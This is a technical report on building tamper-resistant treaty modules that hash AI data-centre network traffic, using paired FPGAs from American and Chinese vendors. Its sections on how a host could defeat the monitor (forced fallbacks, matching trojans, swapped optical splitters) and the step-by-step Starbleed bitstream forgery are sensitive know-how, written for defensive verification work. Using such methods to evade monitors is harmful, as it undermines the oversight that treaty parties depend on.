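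Writing a separate hardware description for each FPGA would protect the pair against a trojan in a common source. It would also leave two designs to inspect and, at least at first, cause more mismatches not caused by tampering. The history of the Boeing 777 suggests that the specification would take most of the effort. The parties could limit the work by writing only the packet-handling circuit twice and sharing the hash core, which is easier to test.

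The secondary computers are also simpler than the primary ones. They lack features such as protection against extreme manoeuvres, and Traverse and colleagues consider them more robust as a result. A treaty module could have a similar fallback that, when the main circuit fails, reports only how many bytes have crossed the link. This would show whether a terabyte had left during the outage, but not what the traffic contained.

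On one A320 flight, an air conditioning failure let the equipment overheat, and both computers that normally control the elevators and ailerons failed. The investigation pointed to a component in one batch of those computers. Traverse and colleagues cite this as one of two cases in which having two dissimilar types of computer helped keep the system available.

As the number of electronics suppliers falls, two design teams that choose their parts independently are increasingly likely to pick some of the same ones. Airbus used to rely on chance to keep its two designs different, but its teams now agree to choose different components. Rival governments would have to do the same for the treaty module, which means exchanging complete parts lists for both circuit boards. Otherwise the Chinese board might use an American power regulator, or both boards might use the same optical receiver.

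### What reactor regulators count as different

Traverse and colleagues say that the rules for airliners do not clearly require a system to tolerate its own design errors, unless the manufacturer wants to put less effort into proving that it has avoided them. The American Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is more demanding about the systems that shut down a reactor in an emergency. Under a policy dating from 1993, applicants must consider what would happen if a common flaw disabled every copy of a digital protection system. If the plant could not cope, they need another means of doing the job that is unlikely to share the flaw.

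The NRC's 1994 guidance, NUREG/CR-6303, distinguishes six kinds of diversity, in design, equipment, function, people, measured signals and software. Under equipment diversity, it gives limited weight to a change of manufacturer. Two fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer count for more than the same design from two manufacturers. Different companies often buy the same chips, so a different manufacturer's name is weak evidence of different hardware. A different processor architecture counts for much more, partly because it requires different compilers and other tools.

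By this standard, an American and a Chinese FPGA could earn substantial credit for equipment, provided that their internal designs differ and neither vendor copied the other's chip. They would earn little credit for software or people if one team wrote the hardware description for both. A reactor can earn credit for using different signals when one system measures pressure and another measures temperature, but the two FPGAs would earn none because the link gives both chips the same light.

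NUREG/CR-7007, which researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory wrote for the NRC in 2010, groups diverse systems into three strategies. The first and most diverse pairs different technologies, such as analogue and digital electronics. The second pairs different digital approaches, such as a microprocessor and an FPGA. The third pairs different architectures within one approach, such as two unlike microprocessors, and a pair of FPGAs from different vendors would fit here. Each strategy also includes other differences, for instance in the people, the logic and the development process, so a different chip vendor alone would not be enough.

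The NRC staff's current review guidance, Branch Technical Position 7-19, lets applicants rule out a common flaw if the system has enough internal diversity, or if they test a simple device under every combination of inputs and internal states. SHA-3 has a 1,600-bit internal state, and its 2^1600 possible values are too many to test. In 2023, the Commission also agreed to let applicants use risk estimates to justify other ways of dealing with common flaws. That approach needs a probability of failure, which engineers can estimate for a design error but not for a decision by a rival government.

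Westinghouse's Advanced Logic System runs no software during operation and puts two copies of its logic on each FPGA. In the basic version, engineers compile one hardware description twice with different settings, which produces two differently structured circuits that should behave identically. For applications that need more diversity, separate teams write two different descriptions. If the treaty pair used one description, its diversity would fall somewhere between that of the two versions, because its toolchains and chips would also differ.

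The RadICS system, made by the Ukrainian company Radiy, instead runs its main logic on one FPGA and uses a separate programmable chip as a watchdog that can put the outputs into a safe state. The NRC approved the Westinghouse platform in 2013 and RadICS in 2019, but each plant that uses either must still analyse how it would cope with a common-cause failure. A watchdog helps when there is a safe state to fall back on, but a treaty module has none that suits both parties.

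### SAFER PATH

The systems above protect against mistakes. *SAFER PATH*, a 2012 paper by Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, instead assumes that commercial processors contain undetected trojans that may activate at any time. The paper argues that the Australian military must buy commercial chips to keep its technical edge but cannot guarantee that they are free of trojans, so it needs ways to use them safely.

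In one earlier design, three processors form a bank and run the same program from one shared memory. A small voting circuit between the processors and the memory allows a read or write only if at least two processors request it. A trojan in one processor therefore cannot fetch data that the program did not request or send data out through the memory. The program also moves from bank to bank as it runs, so each processor receives only fragments of it. The user has to trust the voting and switching circuits, but not the processors.

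The prototype had 30 copies of the Leon3, an openly available processor design, in ten banks on a single Xilinx FPGA. Beaumont and colleagues measured how much of the chip each part used.

| Part of the prototype | Lookup tables | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| One processor core | 2,516 | 1,221 |
| Trusted logic for one bank of three | 359 | 5 |
| Trusted logic for ten banks | 1,096 | 13 |

The trusted logic for all ten banks was less than half the size of one processor and made up about 1.4% of the total logic. One bank with its voter used about 3.1 times as many lookup tables as a single processor. Voting did not slow the program, but switching between banks did. In a test that expanded a 128-bit encryption key, the program switched banks 44 times and ran about 2.3 times slower. No processor had access to more than 32 bits of the key at any one time.

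Beaumont and colleagues then imitated trojans. When they made one processor in a bank request the wrong data, the other two outvoted it and the program continued correctly. When all three made different requests, the system reset itself. When two made the same false request, the request went through. The design enforces "only majority behaviour", they write, and cannot determine what the correct behaviour would be. The treaty pair has the same limitation when both chips are corrupt.

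Beaumont and colleagues never tested processor diversity, the part of their design that matters most for the treaty module. The design calls for processors with the same specification from independent vendors, made with different tools in different factories. Thirty identical cores on one chip do not provide that diversity, as Cankaya also points out. Beaumont and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that diversity only prevents identical trojans and that their analysis of the voting therefore still holds. That is true of the voting logic, but independently designed processors would seldom make the same request in the same clock cycle, which also rules out lockstep for the pair of FPGAs.

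Moving a program from bank to bank also protects against leaks, which the pair does not. A module could do the same by dividing groups of packets among ten pairs of chips, so that a corrupt chip received only a tenth of the traffic. Each pair could still hash whole groups and compare the results. However, an optical splitter sends all the traffic to every chip, so an electronic device would have to divide it, and both parties would have to trust or check that device. Ten pairs would also cost ten times as much as one, and a short secret such as a password would still pass intact through a single pair.

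### Other designs for untrusted hardware

Mal-Sarkar and colleagues adapted triple redundancy for FPGAs that may contain trojans. Ordinary triple redundancy runs three copies of a circuit all the time. In their version, two copies run and a third starts only when the two disagree. The copies do the same job with different internal structures, so a trojan planted at one spot on the chip is less likely to affect them all in the same way. They report that the design needs less power than ordinary triple redundancy and offers similar or better protection.

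All the copies were on one FPGA, so the design offers no protection if an attacker controls the whole chip. The sleeping copy does much the same job as a neutral third chip that rechecks only disputed packets.

Mavroudis and colleagues' 120-chip device, described earlier as a precedent for combining untrusted suppliers, handles keys instead of comparing results. They found that decryption and signing took less than 1% extra computing time, because most of the work happens inside the chips anyway. That figure does not apply to the treaty module, because hashing offers no way for each chip to work on a meaningless fragment of the data with little extra computation.

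Other researchers have kept the hardware the same and varied the program. N-variant systems, which researchers at the University of Virginia introduced in 2006, run several versions of a program on the same input and, according to Cankaya, withhold the output until the versions agree. In one scheme, the first version uses only memory addresses starting with 0 and the second only those starting with 1. An attack that sends the program to a particular address can succeed in at most one version, so the versions diverge and the system raises an alarm. This protection does not rely on chance or secrecy, because no address starts with both digits.

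A treaty module cannot easily copy this trick, because both chips have to process the same bytes. Beaumont and colleagues mention related defences that scramble data before it reaches an untrusted part, so that an attacker cannot use the data as a trigger. Scrambling works for a memory or a hard disk, which only has to store and return data, but a hash circuit has to calculate with the real bytes. If the host encrypted its traffic before the module hashed it, outsiders would find it much harder to get a chosen trigger into the chips. But the host would know the key and could choose data that encrypted to the trigger it wanted.

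*TrustGuard*, a Princeton doctoral thesis by Ghosh (2017), describes a system that puts a small trusted chip called the Sentry between an untrusted computer and the outside world. The computer must prove to the Sentry that anything it sends out came from running approved software correctly. Ghosh and colleagues later reported that this slowed the computer by less than 15% and that describing the Sentry took less than half as much code as describing a simple processor. The Sentry can block false or stolen output, but it cannot make a sabotaged computer work.

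Rivals would have to agree on who makes the Sentry, as with the comparator in the treaty module, and could again use one from each party. The Sentry's advantage is that checking a processor's work can be simpler than doing it. But the only practical way to check a hash is to calculate it again, so a Sentry for the example module would need its own hash circuit, and two rival Sentries would be equivalent to the pair of FPGAs.

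The more recent Verde (2025) compares the outputs of AI models across several types of Nvidia processor. These processors can round numbers differently depending on the order in which they add them, so Verde controls the order of operations to get bit-for-bit identical results, according to Cankaya. If two parties still disagree, a referee finds the first step where their calculations diverge and repeats only that step. This would be useful in the guarded facility where computers later repeat the host's declared work. It is less useful for the network module, since hashing needs no rounding and a referee could recompute a whole hash with little computation. The module's hard cases are disagreements between the chips about what the light contained, and Verde's referee cannot settle these because it works only if both parties accept the same input.

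### An opponent who picks the moment

Traverse and colleagues remark that their protections against faults are also valuable against malicious attacks. This is reasonable for an attack that affects only one type of computer, but the safety calculations assume that failures are independent, and an opponent can break that assumption. Aviation rules require that any catastrophic combination of failures have a probability of about 10^−9 per flight hour, and engineers meet that target largely by multiplying the probabilities of the individual failures.

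For the example module, the assumed rate of harmful memory upsets was 100 per billion hours for the American chip and 740 for the Chinese chip. The chance that both chips suffer one in the same hour is about 7.4 × 10^−14. Across 1,000 modules, that would happen about once in 1.5 million years, and even then the two errors would almost never produce the same false hash. This probability is irrelevant if a host has corrupted both chips, because the host chooses when to trigger the false hash.

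Safety statistics cannot measure how hard it is to build two matching trojans and get them into the right chips. Better evidence would come from trials in which teams from both governments plant trojans in replica modules and try to get a false hash past the comparator.

An opponent can also exploit the fallbacks that let safety systems tolerate failures. If all three of the 777's primary computers fail, the pilot can switch them off and send commands to the control surfaces more directly. No one gains from triggering that fallback, but the host of a treaty module might gain a great deal from forcing it into a simpler mode that recorded only traffic volume, perhaps just before sending something it wanted to hide. The parties should therefore limit how long a fallback can last and reduce the link's speed while it is active.

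A clean service record is also weaker evidence against trojans than against accidental faults. Airbus's electronically controlled aircraft had flown more than 40 million hours by the time Traverse and colleagues wrote. If a particular accidental fault had never appeared in that time, engineers could say with 95% confidence that its rate was below about 7.5 × 10^−8 per hour, assuming conditions stayed the same. A fleet of treaty modules could build up the same record with a trojan in every chip, because the attacker might not yet have had a reason to use the trojans.

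## Weaknesses both chips can share

A common-mode weakness is a flaw or event that makes both chips fail together. It can put the same false hash on both sides of the comparator, and the gate then releases that hash. The best evidence on how often separately made designs share mistakes comes from software, where researchers have collected many versions of the same program and counted how often they fail on the same input.

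### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers who want reliable software sometimes ask several teams to write the same program and then compare the results, a method called N-version programming. Its promised benefit depends on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared every output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

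Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight programs failed together twice. The statistical test rejected independence at the 99% level, with a score of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

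Their tables also show how a pair would have done. The average program failed on 702 inputs in a million, and the average pair failed together on 13. Adding a second program therefore removed about 98% of the failures, but joint failures were still 36 times as common as the 0.36 in a million expected if the programs had failed independently. Some pairs were much worse than the average. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on the same 323.

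Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused any of the shared faults. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

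Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist and leading advocate of the method, objected with several former students that a more rigorous process would have removed most of these faults. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* points out that the critics had never tested independence themselves. A NASA-led group had, using 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, and its paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson. Redundancy still helped in both experiments. Groups of three programs failed about 17 times less often than single programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment and 30 times less often in the NASA-led one.

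One of the critics, Mark Joseph, argued that a multi-version system gives a wrong answer only when the versions make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. Both points apply to the treaty module, where the monitor gets no hash if the chips' errors differ and a false hash if they match. Knight and Leveson counted every joint failure, whether or not the wrong answers matched, so their figures are an upper limit on how often a comparator would pass a wrong answer.

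Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They used five coding agents and 23 models, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba, and had each model write the program in three languages. Forty-eight of the 69 programs passed the entry test. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, against an expected 115. The most common mistake was to draw the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Using models from different companies and writing in different languages gave much less protection against shared failures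 than one might expect.

### Why some inputs defeat everyone

Eckhardt and Lee proposed an explanation in 1985. They gave each input a difficulty, θ, the proportion of all possible versions that would fail on it. The chance that one randomly chosen version fails is the average of θ over all inputs, *p*. The chance that two fail together is the average of θ², which equals *p*² plus the variance of θ. Failures are independent only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 1% of inputs each cause half of all versions to fail, and the rest cause no failures. A single version then fails 0.5% of the time, and two versions fail together 0.25% of the time, 100 times the rate under independence.

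Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions made by different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which measures whether the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. The covariance can be negative. If one method tends to mishandle very short packets and the other very long ones, the two versions fail together less often than independence would predict. The module should therefore use methods that differ on the hard inputs, which for a hashing circuit are unusual packets. For example, Ethernet pads very short messages with extra bytes, and two teams could easily make the same wrong assumption about whether to hash the padding.

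Studies of commercial products from competing companies are more encouraging. Gashi, Popov and Strigini (2004) collected 181 bug reports for four database servers and checked whether each bug also affected the other three. No bug made more than two servers fail, and only four caused identical failures in two servers that a comparison would have missed. Garcia and colleagues (2011) examined published security flaws in 11 operating systems. Excluding flaws in applications, more than half of the 55 possible pairs shared at most one remotely exploitable flaw, though systems descended from the same code shared many more. Both studies could count only reported flaws.

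### The beta factor

Safety engineers often reduce all this to one number, the beta factor, which is the share *b* of a component's failures that strike both copies. If each chip fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is about

*b* × *p* + ((1 − *b*) × *p*)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. With *p* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1, the result is 0.00108, almost eleven times the 0.0001 expected if the chips failed independently.

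| Share of failures in common (*b*) | Both fail if *p* = 0.01 | Both fail if *p* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 925 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 199 | 1 in 2,000 |

When *b* is 0.1, making each chip ten times more reliable makes the pair only about ten times more reliable, compared with a hundred times if the chips were independent. Effort therefore improves the pair more when it goes into removing shared parts than into perfecting each chip. The average pair in the 1986 experiment corresponds to a *b* of about 0.02.

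Nobody can measure *b* for the treaty module. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that even for accidental faults, no experiment can establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. The formula also averages over ordinary inputs, but a host can choose its own. A host with a replica of an average pair from the 1986 experiment would find an input that defeats both programs after about 77,000 random tries, and could then use it every time. An opponent who knows which parts the chips share will also attack those parts first, so *b* is much higher for actual attacks than for accidents. Any value the monitor or the host chose would reflect its beliefs about the other's intentions and skill. It is more useful to examine what the chips have in common at each layer of the module.

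### One source, one hash function

If both chips run the same hardware description, *b* is 1 for every mistake in that description. The Boeing 777's common source program had the same weakness. An engineer might also plant a mistake and call it an oversight if anyone noticed.

One remedy is a second description by a different team. Another is formal proof, in which software shows that the description does what a mathematical specification requires for every possible input. Equivalence checking shows only that two circuits behave alike. The hash core suits formal proof because the SHA-3 standard defines every output bit. The proof would take some months of work by specialists, of whom there are few, and both governments would have to trust the proof software. Formal proof helps less with the packet-handling circuit, because a circuit that mishandles padding could still be proved to meet a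 specification that omits padding.

The chips could also use different hash cores that both follow the standard. One core might perform one round of SHA-3 per clock cycle while the other performs two. Inspectors would have a second core to check, but the difference should cause no extra mismatches once both cores are correct.

Different cores would not help if someone found a mathematical weakness in SHA-3 itself. A host that could find other data with the same hash could later show the monitor clean data, and the two chips would still agree. To guard against this, each chip could compute a second, unrelated hash of the same traffic, such as SHA-256. SHA-256 processes 512 bits in 64 steps, so a simple circuit running at 300 MHz would handle 2.4 Gb/s, and the example link would need about 42 of them. Cryptographers have attacked SHA-3 in public for well over a decade without finding a practical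 break, so most parties would probably decide that a second hash isn't worth the extra circuits.

### Tools and circuits from the same suppliers

Each FPGA vendor supplies its own software for placing a circuit on its chips, but vendors often license the synthesis step from another company. Synplify, from the American company Synopsys, has come with the design software of Lattice and Microchip in the United States and of Gowin in China. If a module paired a Gowin chip with one from Lattice or Microchip, Synplify might process the source code for both. A bug in its early stages, which interpret the source code, would be the most likely to affect both chips, because the later stages fit the circuit to each chip's particular lookup tables.

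The remedy is to use a different synthesis program for each chip. Open-source tools make this possible for some chips. Project X-Ray has documented the Xilinx 7-series in enough detail for others to write software that produces its bitstreams. Mender's *Building and packaging FPGA bitstreams for the Zynq-7000 (without Vivado!)* shows how to build them with the open-source programs Yosys and nextpnr instead of the vendor's toolchain. The process runs inside one fixed software package, so anyone can repeat it.

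Relying on open tools would limit the parties to older chips, since these tools rarely support the fast transceivers that a 100 Gb/s link needs. The parties would also have to avoid using Yosys for both chips, because it would then become the shared component. If they use it to check one bitstream, they should build the other with a different tool.

Licensed circuit blocks raise the same problem. An FPGA contains transceivers, memory controllers and Ethernet blocks, and its vendor may have licensed some of them from a specialist firm that also supplies its competitors. The parties can write their own versions of any block in the programmable part of the chip, but they can't replace a transceiver built into the silicon, so they need to know where it came from. Vendors are reluctant to publish the sources of their blocks, but a neutral auditor could compare the American and Chinese vendors'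 confidential lists and report only the overlaps. This would be a modest use of the neutral bodies and privacy-preserving data sharing that Ilhan and colleagues recommend.

### Factories

The Atlantic Council's *To secure reprogrammable chips, the US must address supply chain risks* (2025) reports that most manufacturing, packaging and testing of American FPGAs takes place outside the United States. AMD, the largest American vendor, has its FPGAs made by TSMC in Taiwan. If the Chinese vendor also used TSMC, someone who had penetrated that one company could tamper with both chips, though they would still have to design two matching trojans because the chips have different layouts.

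Chip factories buy much of their equipment from the same firms. The Atlantic Council report singles out ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing circuits on silicon, and warns that its complex software could be a route for hardware attacks. This danger seems remote for the module. A printing machine reproduces whatever pattern the factory gives it, and an attacker using the machine to add working circuitry would have to alter many matching layers without ruining the chip, so tampering with the pattern would be easier.

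The parties can require that the two chips be made, packaged and tested in different factories. This narrows the choice of chips, since few factories outside China make advanced FPGAs. Cankaya notes that FPGAs with a hardened supply chain already exist and that armed forces use them in air-defence networks, so the American side might start with those.

Trade restrictions may already be helping to separate the two supply chains. In September 2025 the United States put Fudan Microelectronics, one of the main Chinese FPGA makers, on its list of restricted companies, under a strict category that, according to Li's *From FPGA to AI*, requires licences for goods under American export control. That gives Fudan a reason to move to Chinese factories and tools. But a treaty might come with relaxed trade restrictions, and the supply chains could then overlap again. To guard against this, the parties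 could buy all the chips and spares for the treaty's lifetime at the start, from batches whose origin they have checked. FPGAs are well suited to this because a single model often stays in production for five to twenty-five years.

### A Chinese chip modelled on an American one

Two chips can also be alike because one vendor copied the other's chip. Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics sells an FPGA called the JFM7K325T. CNX Software's *Fudan Micro JFM7K325T is a clone of AMD Embedded Kintex 7 325T* reports that a 2022 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also labelled it a clone. The article lists the Fudan chip at 326,080 logic elements, the same number that the distributor element14 lists for the American chip.

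It is unclear how closely Fudan's JFM7K325T copies the Xilinx chip. Fudan's website had no information about the JFM7K325T when CNX Software wrote about it. One reader commented that its bitstream was not fully compatible with the Xilinx chip's, while others suspected that the chips were relabelled or refurbished Xilinx parts. No public source seems to show whether the JFM7K325T accepts Xilinx bitstreams, or how much of the internal design Fudan redrew.

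This matters because the American original has a serious flaw. Most FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off and reload it, as a bitstream, from a separate memory chip at the next start. To stop tampering, vendors let customers encrypt the bitstream and add an authentication code, a kind of checksum that only the holder of a secret key can compute. *The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2021) describes how to defeat this protection on all Xilinx 7-series chips, and partly on the older Virtex-6. The flaw became public in 2020 under the name Starbleed.

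The chip decrypts the bitstream and carries out the commands in it before checking the authentication code. An attacker alters the encrypted file so that one 32-bit word of the decrypted design goes into a register that normally holds a restart address. The chip then finds that the authentication code is wrong and resets itself, but the reset does not clear that register. The attacker reads out the word and repeats the process for the next one. Recovering the whole bitstream of a mid-sized chip took 3 hours and 42 minutes. The attacker can also use this method to encrypt a new bitstream that the chip accepts as genuine, because the key for the authentication code is inside the encrypted file. The attack needs only access to the chip's configuration port, with no special equipment. Xilinx confirmed the flaw within a day of the researchers' report and said that only new silicon could fix it.

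If the module paired a Xilinx 7-series chip with a Fudan chip that had inherited the flaw, a host left alone with the module for an hour could use the same method to load forged bitstreams into both chips. It could build both bitstreams from one doctored source, so the false hashes would match. This would be much easier than corrupting two vendors.

No one seems to have published a test of Starbleed on a Chinese FPGA, but that is little evidence that Chinese chips resist it. *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023), which surveys bitstream encryption at the four leading American vendors, warns that researchers have concentrated on Xilinx because of its market position and availability, so a shortage of known attacks on other brands does not mean they are safer. Starbleed does not affect Xilinx's newer UltraScale and UltraScale+ families, but *JustSTART* (2024) describes a different way around their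 authentication.

The parties could test for shared weaknesses themselves. *JustSTART* uses a fuzzer, a program that feeds a chip large numbers of slightly altered bitstreams and records abnormal reactions. On a Xilinx chip, the fuzzer exposed Starbleed directly, starting from little more than the public documentation. Running a similar program on a Fudan chip would be cheap. CNX Software found boards advertised with the JFM7K325T for $340 to $460, but given its readers' doubts, a laboratory should first open the package and check who made the chip inside.

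Even if the test found nothing, a copied chip is a poor choice for the pair, because it could have inherited flaws other than Starbleed. The parties should prefer a Chinese chip with its own architecture. The drawback is that inspectors could not reuse Project X-Ray's documentation, much of which might apply to a chip close enough to the 7-series to share its flaws.

The module should also not rely on bitstream encryption, since both governments already know its design. On Xilinx chips, leaving encryption off also keeps open the port that inspectors need to read back the configuration. The keys that sign the hashes are secret and should never be part of the bitstream. Without encryption, protection against forged bitstreams depends on guards and seals, and on comparing the configuration with the agreed file.

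### Power, clocks and light

The chips can also share other parts of the module. If one power supply feeds both, the host can briefly interrupt it, making both chips lose the same packets and restart together, after which their hashes match again. The numbered markers in the traffic would reveal the gap if each hash carries its marker's number. Storing both bitstreams in one memory chip would be worse, because an attacker could change both circuits by replacing that chip.

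Each party should therefore supply a complete board for its own chip, with its own power regulator, clock, start-up memory and backup battery. These parts are cheap compared with a large FPGA. The greater burden is inspecting twice as many components, any of which could hide a transmitter. The boards still share a sealed box and its cooling, so the module also needs temperature sensors and should report when it is too hot to be reliable.

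The optical splitter is easier to overlook. If one splitter feeds both chips and the host replaces it with a device that injects a recording, both chips will hash the recording and their hashes will match. Two splitters at separate points on the fibre, one from each party, would force the host to replace both. This diverts almost no extra light. A single splitter that diverts 10% and divides it between the chips gives each 5%, and two splitters in a row that each divert 5% give nearly the same. Both must come after the laser that retransmits the traffic, and inspectors must be able to see all the fibre from that laser to the building's exit.

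### Identical or independent logic

The hardest choice is whether the two chips should run the same hardware description. Separate descriptions, like Airbus's separate programs, would guard against a flaw in a shared description, but they would require more inspection and produce more mismatches with harmless causes.

The 1986 experiment suggests that separate descriptions would expose most accidental mistakes, but far from all, because people tend to make mistakes in the same places. Both descriptions would still follow the same specification, and during the negotiations an opponent might try to leave an ambiguity there that it could exploit.

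Even rare innocent disagreements between the two versions would add up. On full links, a fleet of 1,000 modules produces about 6 × 10^15 hashes a year. If the versions disagreed on one in a trillion, the fleet would have about 6,000 mismatches a year, compared with about seven from cosmic rays. These mismatches are easier to explain than a flipped bit, because the same packets cause the same disagreement every time and engineers can reproduce it in simulation. But until engineers fixed the fault, a host that found such a packet and kept quiet could send it whenever it wanted a gap in the record and blame the bug.

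How the parties compare results also affects how different the versions can be. Avizienis's group at UCLA checked intermediate results as well as final ones, so its 64-page specification had to prescribe the algorithms and the order of the steps. Knight and Leveson, whose own requirements document ran to six pages, argue in their reply that the UCLA programs were practically identical in design. The treaty module should compare only finished hashes, so that each team can arrange the inside of its circuit as it likes.

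Cost used to be the main argument against independent versions, since a second program costs about as much as the first. AI coding agents have changed that for software, as Shape of Code points out, and may do the same for hardware descriptions. Because the agents share mistakes, they are a doubtful source for the second version, but they would be more useful for testing the specification. Ron and colleagues found that failures clustered in a few hard or ambiguous conditions. The parties could have dozens of agents write the packet-handling circuit, run all the versions on the same odd packets, and study every case where their outputs differ. This would probably reveal an ambiguity about padding within days, but it would not reveal a mistake that every agent made, so engineers should still write test packets by hand.

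For the example module, the best compromise remains a formally proven shared hash core, with a separate packet-handling circuit from each government. If a treaty had to start within weeks, the parties could begin with the same circuit description in both chips, since they can reprogram FPGAs later. Meanwhile, the second version would run in a spare module on the same traffic, with its hashes staying inside the building. Once its output had matched the first version's for several months and it had handled a large set of deliberately strange packets, the parties could load it into one of the two chips.

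## What the second chip costs

The second chip adds between about $50,000 and $90,000 to the parts bill of an AI data centre that costs billions. Engineers must also build the circuit with two unrelated toolchains, keep both chips in stock for years, and move each chip legally across a border. The number of chips a module needs depends on how much traffic each can handle.

### What each chip has to do

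An FPGA's clock is far slower than a 100 Gb/s link, so the chip must process many bits in parallel. At 512 bits per clock cycle, it needs a clock of about 195 MHz if every cycle carries a full load. A 65-byte packet is one byte too long for a single cycle, so it takes two. Ethernet also adds 20 bytes of spacing and markers to each packet, so a full link carries 147 million 65-byte packets a second, and the chip needs a 294 MHz clock to keep up. A 1,024-bit path would never need more than about 168 MHz. It takes more wiring and logic, but it may suit the slower of the two chips.

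American chips already run this fast. *LiHA* (2026) describes a packet-authentication circuit on an AMD card with two 100 Gb/s ports, in which every step fits into a 4-nanosecond clock cycle (250 MHz). A 512-bit path at that clock rate carries 128 Gb/s.

Hashing takes more parallel circuits. SHA3-256 absorbs 1,088 bits at a time and mixes them in 24 rounds. A simple core performs one round per cycle, so at 200 MHz it handles 1,088 × 200 million ÷ 24 bits a second, or 9.07 Gb/s. Eleven cores fall just short of the link's speed, so each direction needs 12. The cores cannot share one hash, because each block depends on the result of the previous one, so each core hashes its own group of packets.

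The number of cores depends on the clock speed and the design. All About Circuits' *NIST SHA-3 Algorithm (Keccak)* describes an open-source core designed for 150 MHz on an older Xilinx chip. A SHA3-256 core at that speed would handle 6.8 Gb/s, so the link would need 15. Sideris, Sanida and Dasygenis (2024), in *Hardware acceleration design of the SHA-3*, reached 24.4 Gb/s on Xilinx's low-cost Artix-7 and 36.4 Gb/s on its high-end Virtex-7. The link would need five of the Artix-7 cores or three of the Virtex-7 cores.

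Slow cores also need memory, because a 64 KiB group arrives in about 5 microseconds but a 9 Gb/s core takes 58 microseconds to hash it. The chip has to store most of the group in the meantime, so twelve cores need about 5.7 megabits of buffer. Groups of 8 KiB would cut that to 0.7 megabits but produce eight times as many hashes, raising the comparator's load from 49 to 391 Mb/s.

### Which chips can keep up

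| | AMD KU15P | Pango PG2T390H | Gowin GW5AT-138 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of vendor | United States | China | China |
| Process | 16 nm | 28 nm | 22 nm |
| Lookup tables | 522,720 | About 244,000 | About 138,000, with only four inputs each |
| Fastest transceivers | 32.75 Gb/s | About 13 Gb/s | 12.5 Gb/s |

Cankaya estimates that reading packet headers and hashing at 400 Gb/s would take less than a quarter of the American chip, a KU15P. Pango's chip also has enough logic, since 12 cores at about 5,500 lookup tables each would fill 27% of it. Gowin's chip would be a tight fit, because its smaller lookup tables each do less work and the buffers alone would take up almost 90% of its memory blocks.

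The Chinese chips' transceivers are the main obstacle. A common type of 100 Gb/s link sends four streams of light at 25.8 Gb/s each, and a 13 Gb/s transceiver cannot read any of them. Both Chinese chips are established products and may not be the fastest available in 2026. The Atlantic Council reports that Anlogic, Gowin and Pango have received substantial government support and started at the low end of the market. A Chinese chip with 26 Gb/s transceivers would solve the problem if its vendor could supply it in quantity.

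Until then, the parties would have to divide the link. The device that retransmits the traffic could send it as ten 10 Gb/s streams, each with its own splitters and numbered series of hashes. Pango's chip has 16 transceivers, enough for one direction, so a module would need two Pango chips and one American chip. Gowin's has eight, so a module would need four Gowin chips. A 9.07 Gb/s core is also slightly too slow for a 10 Gb/s stream, so its clock would have to rise to 221 MHz.

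Another option is a gearbox, a chip that converts four fast streams into ten slow ones. It would have to sit on the Chinese board and come from a supplier the monitor trusts, because a corrupted gearbox could feed the Chinese FPGA false data. If traffic is light, the parties could instead use 40 Gb/s Ethernet, which sends four streams of about 10 Gb/s that either Chinese chip can read directly.

The pair can run only as fast as its slower chip. If the Chinese chip could hash only 90 Gb/s of a full 100 Gb/s link, the backlog would fill a gigabyte of memory in 0.8 seconds, and the chip would then start dropping packets. A host could cause this deliberately by filling the link. The retransmitting device should therefore cap the link at a speed that both chips can sustain.

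### The bill for one data centre

Cankaya calculates that 400 Gb/s of outside bandwidth is enough for 100,000 AI accelerators, assuming they produce 200 million tokens a second and each token leaves in its own packet, which wastes bandwidth. That traffic would fill four links like the one in the example. With two modules on each link, the data centre would need eight modules.

The table uses the prices in Cankaya's estimate from April 2026, $5,000 per FPGA and $450 per transceiver. Both are deliberately high, and the KU15P costs about $4,000 in volume. The table uses the same price for a Pango chip as for an American one, although the Pango chip may well be cheaper. It also includes three transceivers for each party's board, two to receive traffic and one to send hashes.

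| Part | One module | Eight modules |
|---|---|---|
| One American FPGA | $5,000 | $40,000 |
| Two Chinese FPGAs | $10,000 | $80,000 |
| Six transceivers | $2,700 | $21,600 |
| Total | $17,700 | $141,600 |

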